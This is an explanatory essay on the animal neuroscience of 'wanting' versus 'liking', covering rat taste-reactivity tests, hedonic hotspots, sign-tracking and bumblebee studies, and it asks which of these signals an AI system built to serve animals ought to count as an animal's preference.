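# Wanting and liking in animals, and which of them an AI should count as an animal's preference

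## When what an animal pursues is not what is good for it

In rats and other mammals, the brain processes that make an animal pursue something are partly separate from those that make it pleasant once obtained. The two usually occur together, as when a hungry rat goes to sugar and enjoys it. But one can occur without the other, and then what the animal pursues is a poor guide to what it enjoys.

In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) used laser light to stimulate part of a rat's amygdala, a brain structure that helps give rewards and threats their importance, whenever the rat came near an electrified metal rod. The rat approached the rod, got a shock, jumped back, and returned within seconds or minutes. This behavior raises the question of what the rat prefers.

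The animal's approaches suggest that it wants the rod, but its startle suggests otherwise. Animal welfare researchers have argued for half a century about how far to trust an animal's choices. Anyone who wants an AI system to serve animals as well as people faces the same question, because the system would need some evidence of what each animal wants.

### Liking, "wanting" and goal value

Liking is the pleasure reaction to a reward as the animal receives it. A baby who licks its lips after tasting something sweet is showing liking. In animals, researchers measure liking mostly from similar movements of the face and mouth.

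Incentive salience is the power of a reward, or a cue for it, to attract attention and motivate pursuit. The smell from a bakery can draw in someone who has just had lunch and wasn't thinking about bread. Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, drives much of this pull. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, calls it "wanting", in quotation marks to distinguish it from wanting in the ordinary sense.

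Goal value is the worth an animal has learned to assign to an outcome and uses when it acts to obtain that outcome. Berridge calls the human counterpart ordinary or cognitive wanting. Someone acts on it when they cross town for a particular loaf because they remember how good the last one was. The three usually agree. If the loaf tastes good, the buyer remembers it as good and finds the smell harder to walk past next time.

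This evidence doesn't establish what an animal consciously feels. Berridge treats liking and "wanting" as core processes that can be observed in behavior and physiology, whether or not they are consciously felt. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for mapping fear circuits in rats, holds that an emotion is a conscious feeling, and that science cannot determine whether an animal that reacts also feels. Berridge replies that nobody has proof of another person's feelings either, and that people can have emotional reactions without noticing them. In one experiment, thirsty volunteers were shown happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Their mood ratings didn't change, but they poured and drank more after happy faces and less after angry ones. So when a rat licks its lips, that is good evidence of a pleasure reaction but weaker evidence that the rat feels pleasure.

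A person can also pursue something without noticing. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes a study in which cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

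### Why people read preferences from behavior

Unlike people, animals cannot say which of two things they would rather have, or by how much, so researchers watch what they do. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual signs of preference: which option the animal approaches sooner, spends longer with, and consumes more of. In their own tests, the researchers gave rhesus macaques two bottles of different liquids for fifteen minutes, then measured how much was left.

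Researchers can also use animals' choices to check human guesses about what is good for them. In 1965 the Brambell Committee, a British inquiry into intensively housed farm animals, objected to fine "chicken wire" as a floor for hens' cages because it thought hens could not grip the wire well. It recommended a heavy rectangular mesh instead. Hughes and Black later housed hens in cages with a different floor in each half and recorded where the birds spent their time. According to *Preference and Motivation Testing* (Fraser and Matthews, 1997), the hens showed no strong preference among the floors, but on the whole they favored the chicken wire.

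Preference tests need care even when the question looks simple. In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, Dawkins (1977) gave hens continuous access to a battery cage and a large pen and found no preference between them. Hens choosing between the cage and an outdoor run clearly preferred the run, though their prior housing strongly affected their choices. Fraser and Matthews note that hens from cages tended to choose the cage at first, but a few minutes in the run were enough to change that.

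Such tests rest on the assumption that animals choose what is in their own interest. This is reasonable to expect, because natural selection should favor animals that seek out conditions that keep them healthy, at least where they live much as their ancestors did. Animals also presumably seek comfort and avoid pain.

There is also evidence that animals tend to choose what is good for them. In work that Nicol (2023) describes in *The Gordon Memorial Lecture*, individual hens chose repeatedly between environments that differed in their provision for foraging, perching and nesting. They tended to pick the same one at least five times out of six. A hen that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C more often than chance would predict, as one would expect if she were weighing the options on a common scale. Most importantly, hens were calmer, preened more and showed less physiological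 stress in the environments they preferred. The match was incomplete, since their preferences had no strong link to how optimistic they seemed in other tests. Still, if a hen's choices were all one knew about her, they would be a reasonable guide to her welfare.

In most of the exceptions that Fraser and Matthews collect, the animal either does not detect the harm or does not anticipate it. Many fish swim away from water polluted with copper, but fish generally fail to avoid phenol, even at levels that kill them, presumably because they cannot detect it. Hens keep using trap-nests, boxes that close behind them and can hold them for hours without food, water or company, probably because a hen does not consider the hours ahead when she enters. The rat at the rod is harder to explain this way, because it goes back after feeling the shock several times.

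### What an AI would have to decide

A value target is what an AI system's builders design it to promote or respect. A preference input is the evidence that counts, under that target, as showing what an individual prefers. Suppose the target is to give every pig in a barn more of what it prefers. The input might be the time each pig spends on straw, how hard it will work to reach another pig, or its pleasure reactions to food. The choice of input could make the barn quite different, even with the same target.

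For people, one well-known proposal is to look past their actual choices to their extrapolated volition, which is what they would want under improved conditions, such as knowing more and thinking longer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision but not his volition, since he would have asked for box B had he known. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humankind would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished ...", to the extent that people's extrapolated wishes agree.

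The proposal covers only humans. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, defends this limit. People might be mistaken about the moral importance of other mammals, and including those mammals from the start could make the mistake permanent. Animals' extrapolated preferences might also be very strange. And animals could still be protected through the humans who care about them. On this plan the builders don't need to define a rat's preference, because what the rat receives depends on what people, on reflection, want it to have.

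The builders of a system that serves animals directly do have to decide what counts as an animal's preference. Moret proposes such a system in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, which would extrapolate the volitions of all sentient beings. Moret draws on Baum's argument that designers cannot leave it to the AI to work out whose views or interests count, how to identify them, or how to combine them. The rat shows why identifying them is hard. A system that starts from the rat's approaches will conclude that the rat prefers to be near the rod, while one that starts from its startle reactions will take the rod away.

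Extrapolation does not obviously spare the builders this choice. More knowledge corrected Fred's mistake, but the rat already knows the relevant fact from experience. Extrapolation, as Yudkowsky describes it, can also leave out desires that a person would rather not have, such as a man's desire to kill out of hatred when he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. It is doubtful that a rat has wishes about its own desires that could rule any of them out. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky advises people who are helping a friend to go no further than the friend would readily agree to after an explanation, but nobody can give a rat that explanation.

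Even with more data on an animal's choices, an AI would still have to decide which of them to count as the animal's preferences. The paper *What do animals want?* (2023) points out that what an animal wants can depend on how well it is already doing, and that breeding and housing change what it finds rewarding, so an AI managing a farm could end up satisfying preferences that the farm had created.

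The system could look after the rat's welfare instead of its preferences, but philosophers disagree about what welfare is, beyond how well an animal's life goes for that animal. If welfare were only pleasure, the rat's pursuit of the rod would count for nothing in itself, and the definition would settle which signal to follow. Defining welfare as only getting what one wants would instead favor the pursuit. Scientists who work with animals tend to use broader notions. Fraser and Matthews count both the animal's experiences and its health and biological functioning. Dawkins (2012), in *What Do Animals Want?*, a talk that shares its title with the paper above, would ask whether animals are healthy and have what they want, partly because she thinks it bad for animals to make their case depend on solving the problem of consciousness. The rat is hard to place on her test because it gets what it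 pursues but is hurt by it.

### How dopamine became the pleasure chemical

For much of the twentieth century this problem was easy to miss, because researchers often measured pleasure by pursuit. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats. The rats kept returning to the corner of a box where they had received a small current, and sometimes chose the current over food. Some pressed a lever more than 1,000 times an hour to receive it, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. Olds (1956) titled his article on the work *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*. The rats had shown that they would work for the current, and researchers inferred from this that it gave them pleasure.

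Dopamine came to be linked with pleasure in a similar way. The paper *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood* describes the early evidence. Antipsychotic drugs, which block dopamine, weakened the high that stimulant users got from amphetamine. Animals worked more for electrical stimulation of the brain when dopamine activity increased. Reducing it disrupted their work for food, drugs and stimulation, and trouble with moving did not explain the change. The neuroscientist Roy Wise concluded that dopamine signals become the experience of pleasure, euphoria and, in a word Berridge quotes, "yumminess".

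Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, also believed that dopamine carried pleasure until Berridge's experiments in the 1980s changed their minds. These used the taste reactivity test, in which the experimenter puts a taste directly into a rat's mouth, so the rat does not have to seek it, and counts the rat's pleasure and disgust reactions. If dopamine carried pleasure, blocking it should have weakened the reactions to sugar, but it did not.

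The researchers then used a nerve poison to destroy almost the whole mesolimbic dopamine system, along with neighboring dopamine pathways. The mesolimbic system consists of midbrain cells that release dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and related regions. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the affected areas. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any reward. Yet their liking reactions were normal when a sweet solution ran into their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a taste. After training that turned them against a sweet taste they had liked, they responded to it with gapes and headshakes. An observer who looked only at what these rats pursued would have concluded that nothing gave them pleasure.

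In 1989 Berridge and colleagues proposed that dopamine gives rewards and their cues a motivational pull, which they named incentive salience. Experiments soon supported this idea. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without liking it more.

Other researchers were slow to accept the idea. According to Robinson and Berridge, opinion began to shift in the 2000s, partly because researchers discovered that dopamine cells often respond more to a cue that predicts a reward than to the reward itself. Another reason was a series of studies in which lowering people's dopamine reduced how much they wanted rewards but not how much they liked them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them. Robinson and Berridge are describing the history of their own theory, but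 the human results also support it and don't depend on interpreting rats' facial expressions.

Some people still hold the older view, including prominent addiction researchers. Robinson and Berridge quote a 2016 article by Volkow and colleagues, who wrote that people with addiction get less euphoria from a drug because it now releases less dopamine.

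## Liking: how pleasure reactions arise and how they are measured

Berridge's argument that dopamine does not produce pleasure began with the faces rats make when they taste something sweet or bitter, so it depends on how well those faces indicate pleasure.

### The taste reactivity test

Parents have long judged whether a baby likes a new food by watching its face. In the early 1970s Jacob Steiner described these reactions systematically in newborns, and Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren soon adapted the method for rats. Murata and Berridge (2026) describe how the test works today in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*. They fitted each rat with thin tubes that opened inside its mouth and gave it at least a week to recover. On a test day they ran one milliliter of weak sugar water into the mouth over a minute. A camera filmed the rat's face and paws from below, using a mirror, and a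 scorer later went through the video frame by frame.

Scorers count three movements as liking. The most common is a rhythmic flicking of the tongue straight out of the mouth, in bouts of up to several seconds. Very pleasant tastes also make the rat push its tongue out sideways, and hold its forepaws to its mouth and lick them as if the liquid were on them, sometimes for half a minute. The disgust reactions are gapes, headshakes, face washing, forelimb flailing and chin rubbing. Scorers treat some other responses, such as letting the liquid drip out, as neutral because plain water produces them too. They also adjust the counts so that common movements don't outweigh rare ones. Each rat gets separate totals for liking and disgust, and the same taste can produce both.

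Human babies respond to sweetness by moving the mouth and tongue in a relaxed rhythm and licking their lips, and to bitterness by gaping, shaking their heads and flailing their arms. Berridge notes that apes, other primates and rats share some of these expressions. Castro, Cole and Berridge (2015), in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, add horses and mice to the list and regard many of the movements as homologous, meaning inherited from a common ancestor. A shared origin makes it more likely that the movements reflect the same process in a rat as in a baby.

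### Why not just measure how much an animal eats?

Simpler tests measure how much sugar water a rat drinks, how fast it licks, or whether it prefers one bottle to another. The results depend on wanting as well as liking, because the animal has to go to the food and start eating. An animal that eats little may not enjoy the food, or may enjoy it but not want it. Drugs that block dopamine, for example, make rats eat less and lick in shorter bursts, which looks like a loss of pleasure, but the rats' liking reactions stay normal.

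Even the amount an animal swallows can be a misleading measure of liking. Rats normally gape at a 3 percent salt solution, which is nearly as salty as seawater. When their bodies are short of salt, they seek out the same solution, drink it and show liking reactions. Castro and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers damaged the central amygdala, the region that Warlow and colleagues stimulated in the rats at the electrified rod. After the damage, rats that were short of salt no longer looked for the solution, and they did not swallow more of it when it ran into their mouths, but their facial reactions still changed from disgust to liking. A researcher who measured only intake would have concluded that the solution had not become pleasant.

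The salt experiments also help show that the face reflects how good or bad a taste is for the animal at that moment, and isn't just a reflex to certain chemicals. A rat's reaction to the same chemical can change. Hunger increases its liking reactions to sugar, and a full stomach reduces them. If researchers give a rat something sweet and then make it sick with lithium chloride, it gapes at that taste the next time. Quite different tastes can also produce the same face. Sugar and dilute salt both produce liking reactions, while bitter quinine and very strong salt both produce disgust.

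### Hedonic hotspots

A hedonic hotspot is a small brain region where certain chemical or optical stimulation increases liking reactions. To find one, researchers inject a tiny amount of a drug at one point in a rat's brain, run sugar water into the rat's mouth, and compare its reactions with those after an injection of plain fluid. They repeat this at other points to build a map. Berridge's laboratory has done most of this mapping.

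Several hotspots have a neighboring "coldspot", where some of the same drugs reduce liking. The table gives the locations that Murata and Berridge list, including the one they found themselves.

| Structure | Hotspot | Coldspot |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens (medial shell) | Front upper quarter | Rear |
| Ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the accumbens | Rear half | Front half |
| Orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead | Front inner part | Rear outer part |
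| Insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain | Far rear | Front |
| Olfactory tubercle | Front inner part | Front outer part |
| Parabrachial nucleus, in the brainstem | Yes | None listed |

Opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine and the brain's own endorphins, increase liking in most of these hotspots. In the accumbens hotspot, drugs that act on any of the three main types of opioid receptor do so. Orexin, a chemical messenger that the hypothalamus makes and that plays a part in hunger and arousal, works in the accumbens, the ventral pallidum and both areas of cortex. That may be one way in which hunger makes food more pleasant. Endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals, also act on hotspots, according to Anselme and Robinson (2015), in *“Wanting,” “Liking,” and Their Relation to Consciousness*. (This is Mike Robinson, not Berridge's longtime colleague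 Terry Robinson.)

The effect of an opioid drug in the ventral pallidum depends on where it is injected. In the hotspot, which has a volume of about 0.8 cubic millimeters, the drug makes rats show more liking and eat more, while in the front half of the structure it makes them show less liking and eat less. Another drug, which blocks the inhibitory messenger GABA, made rats eat more wherever in the ventral pallidum researchers injected it, but it didn't change their liking reactions at any of those sites.

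The rear of the ventral pallidum also seems necessary for normal liking. In 1962 Philip Teitelbaum and Alan Epstein reported that rats with damage to the lateral hypothalamus stopped eating, and resisted sweetened milk or let it dribble out of their mouths. This suggested that the hypothalamus was needed for food to taste good. Later researchers made smaller, more precise injuries. Rats with damage only to the hypothalamus still stopped eating, but they did not show more disgust at sugar. Disgust increased only when the damage reached the neighboring ventral pallidum. When Castro and colleagues reviewed this work in 2015, the rear of the ventral pallidum was the only place in the brain where damage was known to replace liking with disgust.

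### The olfactory tubercle experiment

The newest hotspot is in the olfactory tubercle, a structure at the base of the forebrain that receives signals about smells and is continuous with the nucleus accumbens. Murata and Berridge placed injection tubes in its front inner part in 13 rats and in its front outer part in another 12. Each rat had four injections, one per day, in an order that varied between rats. One contained an opioid, one orexin, and one muscimol, which mimics GABA and quiets nerve cells. The fourth contained plain fluid, for comparison. The rats were given the sugar water 25 minutes after each injection.

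In the inner part, the opioid raised liking reactions to 173 percent of their level after plain fluid, orexin to 183 percent and muscimol to 198 percent. Rats occasionally show disgust even at weak sugar water. The opioid cut those disgust reactions to 36 percent of their usual number, and orexin cut them to 49 percent. In the outer part, none of the drugs increased liking reactions, and the opioid reduced them to 61 percent.

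The drugs seem to have amplified the rats' response to the taste rather than simply making their mouths move, because the researchers saw no liking movements after the injection until the sugar arrived. The evidence for the hotspot is also strong because three different drugs had similar effects at neighboring points. The evidence for a coldspot is weaker. When the researchers analyzed all the treatments in the outer part together, they found no significant effect, and only the separate comparison of the opioid with plain fluid was significant. They also tested only one dose of each drug and one strength of sugar.

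Muscimol in the tubercle has the opposite effect to muscimol in the rear of the ventral pallidum, which makes rats gape at sugar. Murata and Berridge suggest that cells in the tubercle, like those in the accumbens, normally suppress activity in the ventral pallidum and other regions. If so, quieting the tubercle would make the pallidum more active, whereas injecting muscimol into the pallidum quiets it directly.

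The researchers also tested whether hotspots work together. In 12 more rats, they measured Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active nerve cells. Around the injection site, the opioid clearly increased activity only within about a quarter of a millimeter. It also appeared to increase activity in the hotspots of the ventral pallidum and the orbitofrontal cortex, but neither increase was significant once the researchers corrected for having tested 22 regions. Among distant regions, only the ventral tegmental area, which contains many of the brain's dopamine cells, still showed a significant increase. The evidence for a network of hotspots therefore comes more from earlier experiments, in which stimulating the hotspot in the accumbens or the ventral pallidum activated the other.

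Berridge describes the set of hotspots as "smaller and relatively fragile" beside the large, robust circuitry that produces "wanting". The maps show that a hotspot takes up only part of the structure it lies in, and that the same drug can reduce liking a short distance away. Damage to one small site can turn liking into disgust. By contrast, the GABA-blocking drug made rats eat more wherever in the ventral pallidum it was given. Ordinary liking reactions do survive an almost total loss of dopamine, but liking is hard to raise above its normal level. Anselme and Robinson think this helps to explain why repeated drug use can sensitize "wanting" and leave liking unchanged.

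### Does the animal feel pleasure?

The most serious difficulty for the taste reactivity test is that rats still make the usual facial movements to sweet and bitter tastes after a surgeon cuts through the midbrain, which stops the forebrain from controlling the face. Steiner saw similar expressions in newborns with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the forebrain never develops. If conscious pleasure depends on the forebrain, these rats and babies react without feeling any. So a liking reaction alone doesn't prove that an animal feels pleasure.

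Unlike in intact animals, hunger doesn't change these rats' reactions, and the rats can't learn to dislike a taste that precedes sickness. Castro and colleagues conclude that the brainstem can produce the movements but that the forebrain controls how they change with the animal's needs and experience. A pattern of reactions that changes with hunger, salt need and learning is therefore stronger evidence than a single tongue flick. Such a pattern shows that the animal's brain is evaluating the taste, but it is harder to establish whether the evaluation feels like anything.

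Berridge mainly objects to people who are confident that animals feel nothing, and doesn't claim to have established that they feel pleasure. Neuroscientists disagree about whether consciousness depends on the cortex or on deeper structures, so anatomy can't yet show whether animals feel pleasure. LeDoux, who would rely on what people say about their feelings, accepts that his doubts also apply to babies, and suggests that infants can react emotionally long before they can feel emotion. Many people will find that harder to believe of a baby than of a rat. But anyone who takes lip-smacking as a sign of pleasure in a baby needs a reason to interpret it differently in a rat.

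Berridge also doubts that speech deserves its special status. People often make up explanations for their own reactions, and paying close attention to a pleasure can weaken it. Speech can occur without feeling, too. In the 1970s some people confided in ELIZA, a simple computer program that turned their statements into questions, and credited it with great sensitivity. In 2018 Berridge expected that programs would soon talk about sunsets well enough to convince listeners that the programs enjoyed them.

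To support his view, he argues that the human studies of dopamine, which began to appear about a decade after the first rat results, agreed with the conclusions drawn from rats' facial reactions. Those studies asked people to rate how much they liked things, so they measured pleasure that people were aware of. The agreement is good evidence that a rat's liking reactions reflect a process that contributes to felt pleasure in humans, but the process could still occur in a rat without the feeling.

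Anselme and Robinson argue that liking works below consciousness even in people, and that a conscious feeling is the perception of this deeper process. They cite experiments with faces shown too briefly to notice, and a patient with severe damage to the insula on both sides of the brain. The patient could not tell sugar, salt and lime solutions apart, and drank them all indiscriminately. When asked to choose among them, though, the patient strongly preferred the sugar, without being aware of any feeling behind the choice. Anselme and Robinson take this as a case of strong liking without awareness. But a choice can also come from "wanting", so the patient may have felt no pleasure because there was little liking to feel. Anselme and Robinson also have trouble keeping liking separate from conscious feeling, since early in the paper they describe liking as "the pleasure felt during the consumption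 of a reward".

### Software that reads faces

Scoring video by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to train software to do it. In *Cracking the Valence Code*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2025) filmed the faces of mice whose heads were held still as the mice received sugar, dilute salt, a bitter liquid or a shock to the tail. They trained a neural network on 29,100 images from ten mice. On trials left out of training, the network identified what the mouse had received about 93 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for shuffled data.

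The faces mice made to sugar and dilute salt resembled each other, as did those they made to the bitter liquid and the shock. The same grouping appeared when the liquids ran in through a tube in the cheek, so drinking movements probably don't explain it. A second network could distinguish pleasant from unpleasant faces in mice it had not been trained on. The ears were especially informative, although the taste reactivity test does not score them. The method also detected reactions to things other than tastes. After an injection of alcohol, the mice's faces became more like the pleasant pattern, and after lithium chloride they became more like the unpleasant one.

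This method does more than count tongue flicks faster, but it is not yet a better measure of liking. The researchers decided in advance which stimuli were pleasant and trained the software to match their labels. A pleasant face might also reflect "wanting", since Chen and colleagues found that the faces were linked to activity in the ventral tegmental area, including its dopamine cells. The taste reactivity test is useful largely because its results don't rise and fall with dopamine, and the same would need to be true of a new measure.

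Other software tracks the body. In *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus*, a program tracked the nose and forepaws of rats as sugar or quinine flowed into their mouths. The rats moved more with quinine, so movement is a convenient sign of disgust, but stillness doesn't necessarily mean that a rat likes the taste.

### Bumblebees

In 2015 Anselme and Robinson wrote that liking was difficult to study in insects because their rigid heads have no expressions to observe. In a study from July 2026, Barron and his colleagues watched bees' tongues instead, in experiments at Southern Medical University in Guangzhou (Barron, 2026, *Bees ‘facial expressions’ may be a sign of their inner lives*). They offered bees from 18 colonies droplets of plain, sweet, salty and bitter water, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Seem to ‘Lick Their Lips’ After Sweet Treats*.

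After a sweet droplet, a bee kept pushing its tongue out and pulling it back even when nothing was left to drink. After a salty one, it backed away, shook its head and wiped its tongue. The researchers dehydrated some bees by briefly warming them to 40°C. These bees drank the dilute salt water and made the tongue movements that usually follow sugar. As with the rats that were short of salt, the reaction depended on what the animal needed.

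The researchers also gave the bees chemicals that affect "wanting" and liking in mammals. Dopamine made the bees more responsive to sugar but did not increase the tongue movements afterward. An endocannabinoid increased the tongue movements without making the bees more eager for sugar. Researchers find roughly the same division in rats. The bee test separates "wanting" from liking less well than the rat test, because a bee has to choose to drink, but the movements that count as liking come after it has finished drinking.

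Barron says the study does not show conclusively that bees feel emotions such as liking. *蜜蜂拥有内心世界* ("Bees have an inner world"; 王, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes a similar caution from Ralph Adolphs, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology. Adolphs accepts that bees evaluate tastes flexibly, but points out that a facial expression is not an emotion, since actors can fake expressions and people with paralyzed faces still have feelings. He concludes that bees have their own kind of emotions, which need not be the same as those of mammals.

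### Pleasures other than taste

Nearly all of this evidence concerns taste, mostly the taste of sugar. Murata and Berridge suggest that the hotspot in the olfactory tubercle may also contribute to the pleasure of flavor, which depends heavily on smell, but they haven't tested this.

Apart from taste reactions, the best-developed measures of animals' facial expressions are for pain. Grimace scales score signs such as narrowed eyes and changes in ear and whisker position. Researchers have adapted them to at least ten mammal species, according to *Behavioral assessment of pain in rodents*. Software is taking over some of this scoring too. In *PainSeeker*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system to score pain in rats, using images of six rats that had orthodontic treatment. The network in *Machine Learning-Guided Video Analysis Identifies Sound-Evoked Pain-Related Behaviors* places 13 points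 on the face of a freely moving mouse and measures how they shift.

These tools could show that a painkiller has made an animal grimace less, but not that the animal enjoys the relief. An animal with a relaxed face may still be in pain, because grimaces after surgery or inflammation often fade within two days, before the pain does.

Researchers have no measure of liking for company, play, comfort or relief from pain that is as well tested as the one for taste. This is partly because an experimenter can put sugar on a rat's tongue without the rat doing anything, but it is much harder to give the rat a companion or a game without its taking part. The measurement then reflects the rat's pursuit of the reward as well as its liking. This would be a serious gap for an AI system managing a barn of pigs. Even if the taste test worked well in pigs, the system could use it to learn which feed they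 enjoyed, but not whether they enjoyed the straw or one another's company.

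## Two kinds of wanting: the pull of cues and the value of learned goals

A pig that pushes open a gate to reach straw may do so because the gate itself has come to attract it, because it remembers that the straw was good last time, or out of habit. The behavior looks the same in all three cases until the animal's needs change or the reward goes bad. Many experiments on wanting therefore change what a rat needs, or spoil its food, and then record what the rat does before it can discover the difference.

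### How a cue acquires its pull

Incentive salience begins with Pavlovian learning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, whatever the animal does. Pavlov's dogs, for example, learned that a bell meant food. In the 1970s the psychologist Dalbir Bindra proposed that a cue for a reward also takes on some of the reward's power to motivate. Frederick Toates added in the 1980s that this power depends on the animal's state when it meets the cue, so the smell of food attracts a hungry person more than a full one. Berridge traces the rules of incentive salience to these two proposals.

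On this account, the brain recalculates a cue's pull each time the animal meets the cue. Past learning links the cue to a particular reward. The current state of the mesolimbic dopamine system, which hunger, stress and drugs can all alter, then raises or lowers the pull without changing that link.

Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, give three signs that a cue has this pull. First, the animal approaches the cue and sometimes tries to consume it. People addicted to crack cocaine, for example, may scrabble after white granules that they know are not cocaine. Second, the cue makes the animal work harder for the reward, even when the reward is absent. Third, the animal will work just to make the cue appear, although the researchers trust this sign less because ordinary habit learning can sometimes produce it.

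To test whether a cue makes a rat work harder, researchers teach the rat to press a lever for sugar and, separately, that a cue predicts free sugar. They then present the cue for 30 seconds at a time while the rat has the lever but no sugar is available. The rat presses in a burst during the cue and slows down when the cue ends. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that the rat may never have pressed the lever while the cue was present before, so a habit of responding to it cannot explain the burst.

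Injecting amphetamine, which raises dopamine activity, into the nucleus accumbens makes these bursts bigger. The rats don't press more than usual between cues, or during a cue that never predicted sugar. If the drug had made sugar seem more valuable in general, the rats should have pressed more throughout the test.

### Sign-tracking and goal-tracking

Cues pull some individuals much more strongly than others. Suppose a lever slides into a rat's cage for eight seconds, and food then arrives in a tray elsewhere in the cage. The rat gets the food whatever it does. Some rats nevertheless run to the lever, sniff and gnaw it, and go to the tray only when the lever withdraws. Researchers call this sign-tracking. Other rats go to the tray as soon as the lever appears and wait there, which is called goal-tracking. The "goal" here is the place where food arrives, and a goal-tracking rat isn't necessarily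 acting on what this literature calls the value of a goal.

*A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (Flagel, Clark and colleagues, 2011) used this difference to investigate what dopamine does. As an animal learns, the response of its dopamine cells moves from the reward to the cue. One theory is that this signal is a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, which the brain uses to learn what predicts what. Another is that the dopamine gives the cue its incentive salience. The two theories are hard to tell apart in most animals because a cue usually becomes predictive and attractive at the same time. But although sign-trackers and goal-trackers both learn that the lever predicts food, only sign-trackers find the lever especially attractive.

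The researchers used two lines of rats they had bred for twenty generations according to how much the animals moved around in a new place. The active line reliably became sign-trackers and the quiet line goal-trackers, and both learned at the same rate. Both lines poked their noses into a hole to make the lever appear briefly, without food, but the sign-trackers did it more.

Flagel and colleagues then measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens over six days of training, in five rats from each line. In the sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever grew and the response to the food shrank. In the goal-trackers, the response to the food stayed the same and the response to the lever did not grow. Eleven rats that had not been selectively bred showed the same split. If the brain needed this dopamine signal for every kind of learning about rewards, the goal-trackers' response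 should also have shifted from the food to the lever.

Before each of seven training sessions in another experiment, rats received a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. Both lines performed poorly under the drug. In an eighth session without it, the goal-trackers went to the tray as readily as goal-trackers that had never had the drug, so they had been learning despite it. The sign-trackers still didn't approach the lever.

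The conclusion that goal-tracking doesn't need dopamine was probably too strong. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* (2019) used a lever to produce sign-tracking and a click to produce goal-tracking, and blocked D1 and D2 dopamine receptors separately. Rats needed D1 receptors to learn either response, but needed D2 receptors only to learn sign-tracking. Flagel and colleagues also measured dopamine in just one brain region, so goal-trackers may have a prediction error signal elsewhere.

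It is better established that sign-tracking depends on dopamine more than goal-tracking does. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a 2026 review, cites experiments in which researchers used light to silence rats' dopamine cells only while the cue was present. These rats had trouble learning to sign-track but learned to goal-track normally. The review concludes that the evidence fits incentive salience better than a pure prediction error.

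### The salt experiment

In most studies the cue has only ever predicted something good, such as sugar, so its pull could simply be a memory of past pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used a cue that had only ever predicted something disgusting. (This is Mike Robinson again, not Terry.)

The researchers fitted twelve rats with mouth tubes, as in the taste reactivity test. A lever came out of one wall with a sound, and then the rat got a squirt of salt water three times as salty as the sea. Another lever came out of the opposite wall with a different sound, and then the rat got a squirt of sugar water. A third lever predicted nothing. After at least fifty pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. When the salt lever appeared, they turned away and sometimes pressed themselves against the far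 wall.

One night the researchers injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together imitate the body's signals of salt deficiency. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so these rats had never been short of it. The next day they were shown the levers again, this time without any fluid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it within seconds and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the slot in the wall before the lever had come out.

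Until then, the rats had only ever found strong salt disgusting, so they could not have learned from experience that it would now be good. General excitement doesn't explain the change either, because the rats treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever. Most of the rats had earlier taken a standard test for sign-tracking and goal-tracking, and both types were equally drawn to the salt lever.

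Later that day the researchers gave the rats the salt water again after each appearance of the lever. Liking reactions were forty times as frequent as on any earlier day, and disgust reactions fell by more than half. But the lever did not become more attractive after the rats found out that the salt was good. Five days later, when their bodies had enough salt again, the lever lost much of its appeal. The rats' most recent memory of the strong salt water was pleasant, so they would have kept approaching the lever if they had been guided by memory alone.

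In a separate group of rats, the researchers used Fos as a marker of recent brain activity. When salt-deprived rats saw the salt lever, Fos rose by 1,700 percent over its level in normal rats in the front half of the accumbens shell, and by more than 450 percent in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine cells lie. Salt deprivation without the lever had weaker effects in fewer regions, and Dayan and Berridge note that it produced no significant increase in the ventral tegmental area. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) provides more direct evidence from recordings of dopamine cells. These cells became less active than usual when a rat with enough salt tasted a salty solution, but in a salt-deprived rat the same taste produced peaks of activity even larger than those for sugar.

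The salt experiment does not separate "wanting" from liking. More than 80 percent of the rats made liking reactions toward the end of the lever's appearance, before they had tasted salt in their new state, so the lever may have become pleasant as well as attractive. Robinson and Berridge also acknowledge that the sugar lever may have prepared the rats to find a metal lever appealing. Even so, the result rules out the idea that a cue attracts an animal only as much as the reward has pleased it in the past.

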